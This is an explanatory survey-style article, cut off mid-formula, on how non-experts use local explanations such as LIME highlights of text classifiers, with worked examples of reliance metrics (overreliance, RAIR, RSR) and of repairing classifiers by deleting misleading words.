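# How people without machine learning training use explanations of a text classifier's predictions

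## Text classifiers, local explanations and the people who use them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a short, fixed list. Spam filters are examples, as are programs that sort reviews into positive and negative or flag toxic posts. Most classifiers also give each label a probability, and the probability of the winning label is the classifier's confidence score. A local explanation is an account of why the classifier gave a particular text its label. It usually highlights some of the words or gives a reason in a sentence or two. For about a decade, researchers have shown such explanations to people with no training in machine learning and measured how they used them.

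### From word counts to neural networks

The linear bag-of-words model is the simplest text classifier still worth using. It counts each word in the text and ignores word order. As *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) explains, the model has one weight for each pairing of a word with a label, multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds up the results for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. With only two labels, one weight per word is enough, positive if the word is evidence for a given label and negative if it is evidence against it. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of that label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to fit texts that people have already labelled.

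A text classifier can also use features other than single words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, score a short film review on six features. Three positive words at 2.5 each add 7.5, and two negative words at −5 each subtract 10. The word "no" subtracts 1.2, three pronouns such as "I" and "you" add 1.5, the absence of an exclamation mark adds nothing, and the logarithm of the review's length adds 2.93. A constant of 0.1 brings the total to 0.83, which the sigmoid function converts to a 0.70 probability that the review is positive.

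A model like this needs no separate explanation as long as the sum is short, because the sum itself shows how the model reached its prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can take them in, even if every weight can be inspected.

Fine-tuned neural classifiers are harder to explain. They start from a network already trained on a large amount of text, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which has roughly 340 million parameters (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the network turns the whole text into a list of numbers, a linear layer turns that list into label scores, and training on labelled examples adjusts the network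 and the layer together. The last step is still a weighted sum, but the numbers in the list no longer stand for words. Each one can depend on every word in the text and on their order, so a reader can't learn anything about "rude" or "clean" from its weight.

Fine-tuned models are still in use. Valdes Gonzalez compared them on four standard English datasets with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, large language models that received only a prompt. The fine-tuned models did about as well or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. For people who have no labelled data, newer language models now do nearly as well as fine-tuned ones. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested systems on ten sets of social-media posts sorted by emotion. The three best systems that had not been trained on the task averaged about one point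 in a hundred below a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the data do not rule out a gap of four or five points. Two of the three were "decision models", products that appeared in September and October 2026 and return a probability for each label on a list instead of free text. The companies that sell the closed decision models do not document how the models calculate those probabilities, so anyone who wants to explain such a classifier has to feed it text and examine the output.

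### Kinds of local explanation

In an invented example, a classifier gives the hotel review "Friendly staff, room not clean" a 0.3 probability of being positive and so labels it negative. There are several quite different ways to explain that label to a reader.

Highlights mark the words that most influenced a prediction, based on a score for each word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several families of methods for estimating these scores. Some delete or replace words and measure how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in the network's inputs. SHAP, a method from game theory, scores each word by its contribution across many combinations of the other words. In the hotel review, highlights might show "not" and "clean" in one colour, as evidence for "negative", and "friendly"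 in another. Some newer methods mark pairs of words or phrases, which suits fact-checking, where the match between a claim and a piece of evidence can matter more than any single word.

Some explanations show similar training texts with the labels people gave them, such as "Nice people, dirty room", labelled negative. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) introduced a classifier that predicts by a weighted vote of training texts, so the texts with the largest weights are the ones that actually contributed most to the prediction. If every weight is low, the reader has good reason to doubt the prediction. These explanations take time to read, because people usually can't compare two reviews at a glance as they can two pictures.

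A rule gives a condition that is enough for the label, such as "contains both 'not' and 'clean'". Anchors, the best-known rule-based method, gives each rule a precision, which is the share of texts fitting the rule that get the same label. A rule therefore applies to more than the text being explained. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, class Anchors as a method for explaining a group of cases and use "local" only for methods that explain a single prediction.

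A counterfactual is a changed version of the text that gets a different label, such as "Friendly staff, room clean." *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals, which must be the closest such text to the original, from weak ones, which can be any text with a different label.

Written explanations give the reason in sentences, such as "The guest complains that the room was dirty." In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) found 65 datasets of human explanations of text, most of them highlights, free text or more structured reasoning. Language models can also write explanations, and Sun distinguishes systems that pick the label and then write a reason, systems that write a reason and then pick the label from it, and systems that learn to produce both together. A reason written after the label cannot have influenced it, but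 one written before might have. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out steps before its answer, also puts the reason first. Researchers introduced it to make answers more accurate and only later used it as an explanation.

These forms of explanation give different information even when all of them are correct. The rule and the counterfactual both show that the prediction depends on "not" and "clean" together, while a reader who sees only a row of coloured words has to guess this.

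### How LIME finds the words

Much of the research on highlights uses LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016. It works on any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. The idea behind it is that a classifier may be hopelessly complicated over all possible texts and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one of them. LIME looks for a small bag-of-words model that imitates the classifier in that neighbourhood, and shows the reader the small model's weights. In symbols:

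explanation(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

x is the text to explain, f is the classifier, and f(x) is the probability it gives to the label in question. G is the set of simple models allowed as explanations, and g is one of them. For text, g gives each word in x one weight and adds up the weights of the words that are present. The function π_x measures how close an altered text is to x. L(f, g, π_x) measures the misfit between f and g by adding up their squared differences on the altered texts, each multiplied by that text's closeness to x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to zero if g uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more. "Argmin" means the g that makes the total as small as possible.

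In practice the computation goes like this:

1. Pick at random how many different words to delete, then pick at random which ones. If a word occurs several times, every occurrence goes.
2. Give the shortened text to the classifier and record the probability. Repeat many times; the standard software makes 5,000 shortened texts.
3. Weight each shortened text by its closeness to the original.
4. Choose the K most useful words and fit their weights to the recorded probabilities by weighted least squares.

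To check the method against a known answer, let the hotel classifier follow an explicit recipe. It starts at 0.5 and adds 0.2 for "friendly" and 0.2 for "clean". It subtracts 0.1 for "not", and if "not" and "clean" are both there it subtracts another 0.5. The full review therefore scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. LIME has no access to the recipe, only to outputs such as these:

| Words deleted | Text left | Probability of "positive" | Closeness |
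|---|---|---|---|
| none | friendly staff room not clean | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| not | friendly staff room clean | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| clean | friendly staff room not | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| friendly | staff room not clean | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| staff, room | friendly not clean | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| friendly, not | staff room clean | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| friendly, staff, not | room clean | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| all but "room" | room | 0.5 | 0.09 |

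The closeness column uses the formula that Mardaoui and Garreau took from the standard software. If s of the text's d different words are removed, the weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²). The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, sets how fast the weight falls as more words are removed.

Five words allow only 31 different deletions, so we can calculate exactly what weights the fit approaches as the number of samples grows. With K set at three, "staff" and "room" drop out and the remaining weights are −0.43 for "not", +0.22 for "friendly" and −0.13 for "clean", with a constant of 0.72. A display would colour "not" as strong evidence against "positive", "clean" as weak evidence against it and "friendly" as evidence for it.

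The weight for "friendly" is about right, and "not" belongs at the top. But LIME gives "clean" a negative weight, even though the classifier scores the word as positive on its own. This happens because a LIME weight averages over many deletions. Deleting "clean" raises the probability while "not" is present and lowers it once "not" is gone. Most texts close to the original still contain "not", so the first effect outweighs the second. The small model also fits imperfectly, giving the full review a little under 0.4 where the classifier gives 0.3. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

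LIME's weights also depend on the bandwidth. If every shortened text counts equally in the hotel example, the weight for "clean" shrinks from −0.13 to −0.02. Mardaoui and Garreau found that in one review the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth near 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. According to their theory, LIME does better on simple classifiers. If a classifier only checks whether one word is present, LIME with enough samples gives that word a weight of one and every other word zero. But because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text can highlight different words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME stays popular despite this well-documented instability, largely because it is fast and fits any model.

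### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a developer trains a second program on reasons that people wrote, so that it produces a fluent sentence for each of the classifier's labels. For a hotel review, it might produce "The guest complains that the room was dirty", which would satisfy almost anyone who had read the review. The program could produce the same sentence even if the classifier had reacted only to the word "not".

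People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, someone who could judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Making better decisions with the explanation than without it doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust labels that come with highlighted punctuation, and their accuracy would go up, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its label. The example is contrived, but it shows that when people do well with highlights in an experiment, their success is evidence that the highlights are useful, and a separate test has to establish whether they are faithful.

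The usual test for highlights is erasure. Comprehensiveness measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency measures how much confidence remains when only those words are kept. In the hotel review, removing "not" lowers the confidence in "negative" from 0.7 to 0.1, and keeping only "not" leaves it at 0.6, so this highlight does well on both measures. Like LIME, erasure has the weakness that it can produce texts nobody writes, such as "staff room not", and a classifier may respond to these in ways it never would to a real review.

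Another check uses classifiers simple enough that the words they rely on are known, which is not the case for a network like BERT. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each used at most ten words in any one review. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words these classifiers used.

Researchers can't test a written explanation by erasing it from the input, because it was never part of the input. Sun describes the common substitute, which is to insert a word that changes the label and check whether the new explanation mentions that word. Critics object that this tests only whether the model's outputs agree with each other, and the question remains open. Jacovi and Goldberg think complete faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation short enough to read has to leave things out. They would rather ask how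 faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular texts.

### Who takes part, and what they use explanations for

Most participants in these experiments are crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that theirs were "by no means machine learning experts" but had a basic knowledge of religion, the subject of the texts. Students are the other common group, including some still at school. A few experiments recruit content moderators or other people whose work resembles the task, but experts are scarce. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 user studies covering all kinds of AI, reports one experiment with 1,250 participants and others with fourteen medical professionals or five radiologists.

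Crowdworkers are convenient study participants, but their results need careful interpretation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns that they often want to finish quickly because their earnings depend on speed, so they may skim an explanation that a person with something at stake would read. Researchers also often assume that crowdworkers are non-specialists. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) argues that researchers should ask participants about programming or machine learning experience before applying the results to lay people, since a crowdworker may well have some.

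Studies differ more in what participants do with an explanation than in who the participants are. The most common task is to accept or reject a single label. For example, the classifier marks a hotel review as fake, and the participant sees the highlighted words and gives a final answer. An explanation helps with this task if it looks different when the classifier is wrong, whether or not it is faithful.

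To choose between two classifiers, a participant has to judge how each will behave on new texts. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME partly for this purpose and tested it on crowdworkers. Participants can also help repair a classifier by picking out words it should ignore, so that a developer can retrain it without them. Both uses depend on faithfulness, meaning that the highlighted words are the ones that drive the classifier's predictions. If they aren't, the participant may choose the worse classifier, or delete words that never mattered and leave the harmful ones in place.

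Some experiments ask participants to predict the classifier's behavior. In forward simulation, they read a text and say which label the classifier will give it. In a variant, they edit a text until they expect the label to change. The correct answer is whatever the classifier does, even when it is wrong, so a person who knows hotels well and reasons sensibly about cleanliness can still do badly.

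Finally, people can use explanations to learn the task itself, for instance by studying which words a classifier associates with fake reviews and then judging new reviews without its help. A faithful explanation of a bad classifier harms this learning, because people pick up the classifier's mistakes from it.

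## How the experiments measure reliance and usefulness

### One trial from start to finish

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive (written by someone who never stayed at the hotel). The classifier was BERT, fine-tuned on labelled reviews.

Participants first read guidelines for spotting fake reviews. In *To Err Is AI!*, for example, they read that deceptive reviews contain more superlatives and that genuine ones say more about where things are in the room. They then answer two questions that test whether they understand the task, and anyone who gets one wrong has to leave. In each trial, participants read a review and mark it as genuine or deceptive. They then see the review again with the classifier's label and with LIME's ten most important words in colour, and either keep or change their answer. They aren't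 told whether the review was genuine before the next trial.

Participants earned £3.80 for a session planned to last 30 minutes (it took 51 on average), plus 5 pence for every right answer in 20 trials. To catch people who skimmed, the researchers ended a review with an instruction to pick a particular answer. Of the 324 people they recruited, 90 failed an attention check, which left 234.

Other experiments use the same basic design with different explanations. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also used genuine and deceptive reviews, but included a condition with written explanations from ChatGPT. ChatGPT received the label and an instruction to give a reason in under 50 words.

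### With or without a first answer

In the two-stage trial above, participants answer once before they see the advice and once after. In a one-stage trial, they see the text, label and explanation together and answer once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer one-stage designs because they resemble much real work. For example, a moderator who opens a flagged post sees the flag straight away.

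A first answer records what each person would have said without help, but asking for it also changes the behavior that researchers want to measure. People may stick to an answer they have already given, and having thought about the text may make them harder to mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment on classifying photographs and found that participants who gave a first answer agreed with the model less often, and their final answers were less accurate.

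Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, timed the first answer differently, letting participants look at the model's label before giving it and showing them the explanation before the second answer. A change between the two answers then reflects the explanation, or simply a second look, rather than the label.

Researchers can also show each version of the display to different people (a between-subject design) or every version to the same people (a within-subject design). In a between-subject design, the groups differ by chance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, tested LIME highlights on deceptive hotel reviews with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. One hundred people saw only the classifier's label, and 99 saw highlights as well. Before seeing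 any advice, the label-only group was right 55.5% of the time and the highlights group 53.9%. After the advice, the figures were 53.9% and 56.3%. Neither gap between the groups was statistically significant. However, the label-only group had lost 1.6 points and the highlights group had gained 2.5, and the difference between those changes was significant. Comparing only the final scores would have missed this effect.

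A within-subject design avoids unequal groups because it compares people with themselves, but they can improve with practice or get tired. A study by He and colleagues combined this design with a between-subjects one. Everyone judged two batches of ten reviews, matched for difficulty in a pilot. Between the batches, three groups did an exercise in finding the classifier's mistakes, while a fourth judged eight ordinary reviews. Accuracy in the three exercise groups fell from 67% on the first batch to 63% on the second. However, the change in accuracy did not differ significantly across the four groups, so the exercise may not have caused the fall.

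### Accuracy, agreement and the two kinds of error

Suppose a classifier with two possible labels is right on 42 texts out of 50. People see its labels and give final answers. Accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and agreement is the share that match the classifier's label. Overreliance is the share of the eight wrong labels that people accept, and underreliance is the share of the 42 right labels that they reject. Error recovery is the share of the wrong labels that people replace with the right one. With two labels, anyone who rejects a wrong label has picked the right one, so overreliance and error recovery add up to 100%. With three or more, the sum can be lower because a person can reject one wrong label and choose another.

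The accuracy of person and classifier together is then:

team accuracy = 0.84 × agreement when the label is right + 0.16 × error recovery when it is wrong

Here are invented results for two displays:

| | Label only | Label and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the label is right | 95% | 97% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 3% |
| Error recovery | 50% | 40% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 60% |
| Agreement over all texts | 87.8% | 91.1% |
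| Team accuracy | 87.8% | 87.9% |

People with highlights accept noticeably more of the classifier's mistakes, but their accuracy hardly changes. Correct labels are so much more common than wrong ones that each extra point of agreement with correct labels offsets a 5.25-point drop in error recovery. If the person's role is to catch mistakes, the highlights have made things worse, and an article that reported only accuracy would not show this.

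People's accuracy can rise even when they can't tell which labels are wrong. If they accept labels at random, their expected accuracy in this example is 0.16 + 0.68 × agreement, where agreement is the share of labels they accept. If an explanation leads them to accept 90% of labels instead of 80%, their expected accuracy rises from 70.4% to 77.2%. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general version of this formula and conclude that researchers should report reliance and accuracy together.

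In a two-label task, the classifier's accuracy, how often participants agreed with it, and their final accuracy are enough to calculate how often they accepted right and wrong labels. In the trial described earlier, the published averages for these were 80%, 66%, and 64%. Participants therefore accepted a right label in (0.80 + 0.66 + 0.64 − 1) / 2 = 55% of all cases. They accepted roughly 69% of the right labels and 55% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not well.

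Complementary performance means that a person and a classifier together are more accurate than either alone. Both displays in the table lead to it if people score below 87.8% on their own. A person who rejects too many labels can't achieve it. With a classifier that is 84% accurate, for example, a person has to accept more than 68% of the labels to have any chance of beating it. Complementary performance can also happen by luck. If a classifier labels seven of ten texts correctly and a person accepts seven of the ten labels at random, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that the person beats the classifier about 18% of the time.

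### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

When a person's final answer matches a wrong label, the label may have misled them, or they may have made the same mistake by themselves. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out that the usual measure of overreliance mixes up these cases. Schemmer and colleagues separate them with two measures that count only texts on which the first answer and the label differ in correctness:

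RAIR = (first answer wrong, label right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, label right)

RSR = (first answer right, label wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, label wrong)

Each bracket stands for the number of texts that fit the description. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Neither rate can be calculated from a one-stage trial, because both denominators depend on the answer people give before seeing the advice.

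In the same example, a hypothetical participant, Ana, is right by herself on 30 of the 42 texts that the classifier gets right and on 5 of the 8 that it gets wrong. After seeing the labels, she corrects 10 of her 12 wrong answers on the texts the classifier gets right, and gives up 1 of her 5 right answers on the texts it gets wrong. Her other answers stay the same. Her RAIR is 10/12, or 83%, and her RSR is 4/5, or 80%. She accepts four of the eight wrong labels, an overreliance of 50%, but she had already given three of those four wrong answers before seeing the labels.

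The same figures show whether Ana adds anything to the classifier. If people never change an answer that the label confirms, a person beats the classifier when

RSR × (first answer right, label wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (first answer wrong, label right)

For Ana, the inequality is 4 > 2, because she corrects four of the classifier's mistakes and changes two of its right answers to wrong ones. She gets 44 answers right, compared with the classifier's 42.

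Researchers need both RAIR and RSR because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations such as highlights. They also lowered RSR by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation.

In the 2023 hotel-review experiment, highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues infer that participants were not just following the support vector machine more often, because that would have clearly lowered RSR. This evidence is indirect, and it is better to test whether the explanation increases acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*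 (2026) reports such a test for written explanations of multimodal AI advice. The explanations raised the share of cases in which people took right advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the test found no difference between the explanations' effects on acceptance of right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

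### Which measures are now common

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with AI advice of all kinds, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They counted how many used each measure:

| Measure | Experiments, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
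| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

Switch fraction and accuracy after initial disagreement cover only texts on which a person's first answer differs from the classifier's label. Switch fraction is how often people then change to the classifier's label, and accuracy after initial disagreement is how often their final answer is correct. Some experiments report nearly all of the listed measures, including the one in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), which used logic questions.

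Two-stage designs have become standard. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recorded a first answer and four had one-stage trials, so some used both. The review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so overreliance probably gets less attention in the field as a whole than these counts suggest.

Authors also calculate overreliance in different ways, so comparing it across experiments requires checking the denominator. By the usual definition, Ana's overreliance is 50%, because she accepted four of the eight wrong labels. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which wrong advice replaces a right answer. This happened to Ana on one of five possible texts, or 20%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis divides that one text by all 17 on which she and the classifier first disagreed, which gives 6%.

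### Choices that decide the result

How useful an explanation looks depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose people score 70% with no help, 85% with the label, 86% with the label and its confidence score, and 86% when highlights are added to both. Researchers can report a gain of 16 points if they compare the display with highlights to no help, but the gain is one point over the label alone and zero over the label with its confidence score. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend the label with its confidence score as the baseline, as Bansal and colleagues did in 2021, and note that many experiments leave it out. The score is usually available anyway, so an explanation should help people more than the score already does.

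The choice of texts matters just as much. Researchers rarely take a random sample, because a good classifier would make too few mistakes to study. The support vector machine in the 2023 experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked 16 reviews, eight of which it had mislabelled. This gives more information about how people handle wrong labels, but the resulting accuracy figure applies only to the selected texts. If half the labels in the 50-text example were wrong and people behaved exactly as in the table, team accuracy would be 72.5% without highlights and 68.5% with them, instead of 84% in both cases. In practice, people might behave differently because they notice that the classifier is often wrong and start to ignore it.

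Some tasks are too easy to use for measuring reliance. If people can judge a 15-word laptop review at a glance, they have no reason to rely on a classifier. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues checked 53 datasets used in research on explanations and found that only 17 had a real application, realistic texts, and a task that takes people some effort or that they do badly.

Participants' behavior also depends on what they know about the classifier. If they know that it is right 80% of the time and that they do little better than chance, they should accept nearly all of its labels. In the trial at the start of this section, nobody told participants this. They guessed that the classifier had been right on about 5.8 out of ten reviews, rather than the actual eight, and thought their own final answers had been better than its labels. Some of their underreliance may therefore come from underestimating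 the classifier and have little to do with the highlights.

In 2024 Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked people with legal training to check claims about confidentiality agreements with help from a fine-tuned language model, Flan-T5-3B. When participants learned the right answer after each decision, they were right on 84.2% of the claims that the model had judged correctly, up from 77.3% without this feedback. These participants could also answer "I don't know", as a careful person might in real life, so that a forced guess would not count as overreliance, but they rarely did.

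The experiments usually motivate participants with small sums of money. A perfect score earned an extra £1 in the 2024 hotel-review experiment and an extra €1.92 in the 2023 one. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers when being right is worth more to them, so low stakes probably inflate overreliance. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers reward crowdworkers in such studies, covers only payment, not other motives such as a moderator's responsibility for a decision.

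Small samples can produce findings that later disappear. A pretest by Schemmer's team had suggested that highlights lower RSR, but the effect was not significant in the full experiment with 199 people. The experiments in the 2026 review had 309 participants on average. The number of texts also matters, but researchers pay less attention to it. In *To Err Is AI!*, 234 participants completed the study, more than the 230 calculated beforehand to be necessary, but each batch of ten reviews contained only two wrong labels. A participant's RSR for a batch is therefore based on at most two reviews, and only four of the 20 main trials show how the participant handles mistakes.

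Finally, many researchers ask people how much they trust the classifier or how useful they find the explanation. Of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review, 20 included such questions. The answers are a poor substitute for observing what people do, and people can find an explanation helpful without doing any better with it. Sun found a correlation of 0.43 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Their reported reliance therefore accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice, and it accounted for just 7% of the variation in how often they used the explanations. In the 2023 hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, even though people took good advice more often when they saw the highlights.

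## Choosing between classifiers and repairing one

A developer with two text classifiers usually keeps the one that does better on a test set, a batch of labelled texts held back from training. But if the test set has the same quirks as the training texts, a classifier that has learned those quirks scores well on it and fails on texts from other sources. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explanations as a second check, since a person who sees which words a classifier uses may notice that they are the wrong ones.

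### Two classifiers that the test set ranks the wrong way round

In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine to tell apart posts from two internet discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Almost 20% of the test posts also contained the word, and only two of those were from the Christianity group.

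The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifier on other data. They also trained a second support vector machine after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier was only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would label half of the web pages correctly. The cleaned classifier still mislabelled three pages in ten.

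Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowdworkers which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each person saw six documents, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side and at most six words in each. The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each. The highlighted words came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method, which keeps deleting the most influential word until the label changes. The documents were chosen either at random or by an algorithm called submodular pick.

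People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because, with 100 people, a percentage has a standard error of up to five points.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that the researchers ran no significance tests and had no group without explanations. The missing group matters less for this task, because people who know nothing about two classifiers will pick the better one about half the time, and people who know only the test accuracies will probably pick the worse one. A bigger limitation is that the researchers created the better classifier by removing words that don't generalize, so the two differed in which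 words they relied on, which is exactly what highlights show. Anyone who knows a little about religion can also see that "Host" in an email header has nothing to do with atheism.

### How submodular pick chooses documents

Few people will read hundreds of explanations, so the ones they do read should cover as much of the classifier's behavior as possible. Submodular pick starts from a table W with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the size of the weight that LIME gives word j in document i, ignoring its sign, or zero if the word isn't in the explanation. The importance of a word is the square root of its column total:

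I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The coverage of a set of documents V is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σ_j I_j × (1 if W_ij > 0 for some document i in V, otherwise 0)

The aim is to find the set of at most B documents with the highest coverage. Here is an invented example with four documents, in which every weight is 1 or 0:

| | posting | host | God | church | moral |
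|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a person has time for two documents. Document 2 has the highest coverage, 4.56, so the algorithm takes it first. Documents 1 and 3 each have a coverage of 3.15 on their own, but they add nothing once document 2 is chosen. Document 4 adds 2.00, so the algorithm takes it second, and the two documents together cover all five words.

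Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large collections, so the algorithm adds one document at a time. Coverage has diminishing returns (submodularity), so the result is guaranteed to have at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage. The method works well for finding flaws like the header words, which have high importance because they appear in many explanations. A word that misleads the classifier in only a handful of documents has low importance, so the person may never see it.

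Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the whole procedure on simulated users. They added ten meaningless words to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation texts, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews with one label and 20% of those with the other, but in the test texts it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points and whose test accuracy differed by at least five. The simulated user looked at some explanations, marked any of the ten words that appeared, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method. Submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few explanations.

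In another simulation, the researchers declared a random quarter of all words untrustworthy. The simulated user had to reject any prediction that would change without those words, and did this better with LIME than with three other explanation methods for all four kinds of classifier tested. But both simulations assume a user who recognizes every untrustworthy word, so they show only that LIME's explanations include those words.

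### Repairing a classifier by deleting words

Ribeiro and colleagues next asked crowdworkers to improve the original, worse classifier. Each person saw ten posts, each with ten highlighted words, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers then retrained it without those words. In the first round, ten people worked from the same classifier, resulting in ten new ones. Five people then worked on each of these, resulting in 50 classifiers, and a third round resulted in 250. None of the participants knew that the web pages existed.

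Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more when submodular pick had chosen the posts. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took three people, working in turn, a total of just under 11 minutes. (All 310 sessions together would take about 19 hours.) People deleted an average of 200 words per final classifier with submodular pick, compared with 157 with random posts. Of those 200 words, 174 were deleted by at least half of the users and 68 by all of them. This agreement suggests that most of the bad words were easy to spot.

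The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. The classifier clearly improved on its starting point, but nobody tried to clean it after reading the same posts without highlights, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the highlights contributed. Some indirect evidence comes from a 2014 experiment by Groce and colleagues, which Ribeiro and colleagues cite. People in that experiment looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection of posts and didn't notice what was wrong with the data, though they had a different task.

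A smaller test used photographs and involved 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to call any animal on snow a wolf and any other animal a husky. After seeing ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the same photographs with explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Everyone saw the photographs without explanations first, so seeing them a second time may account for some of the change.

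### Explanatory debugging

Deleting words is a crude way to correct a classifier. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, gave people finer control with EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email inbox and sorts messages into folders. In their experiment, the folders were for hockey and baseball. The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which estimates how likely each word is in each folder:

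P(word in folder) = (F + p) / (total F + total p)

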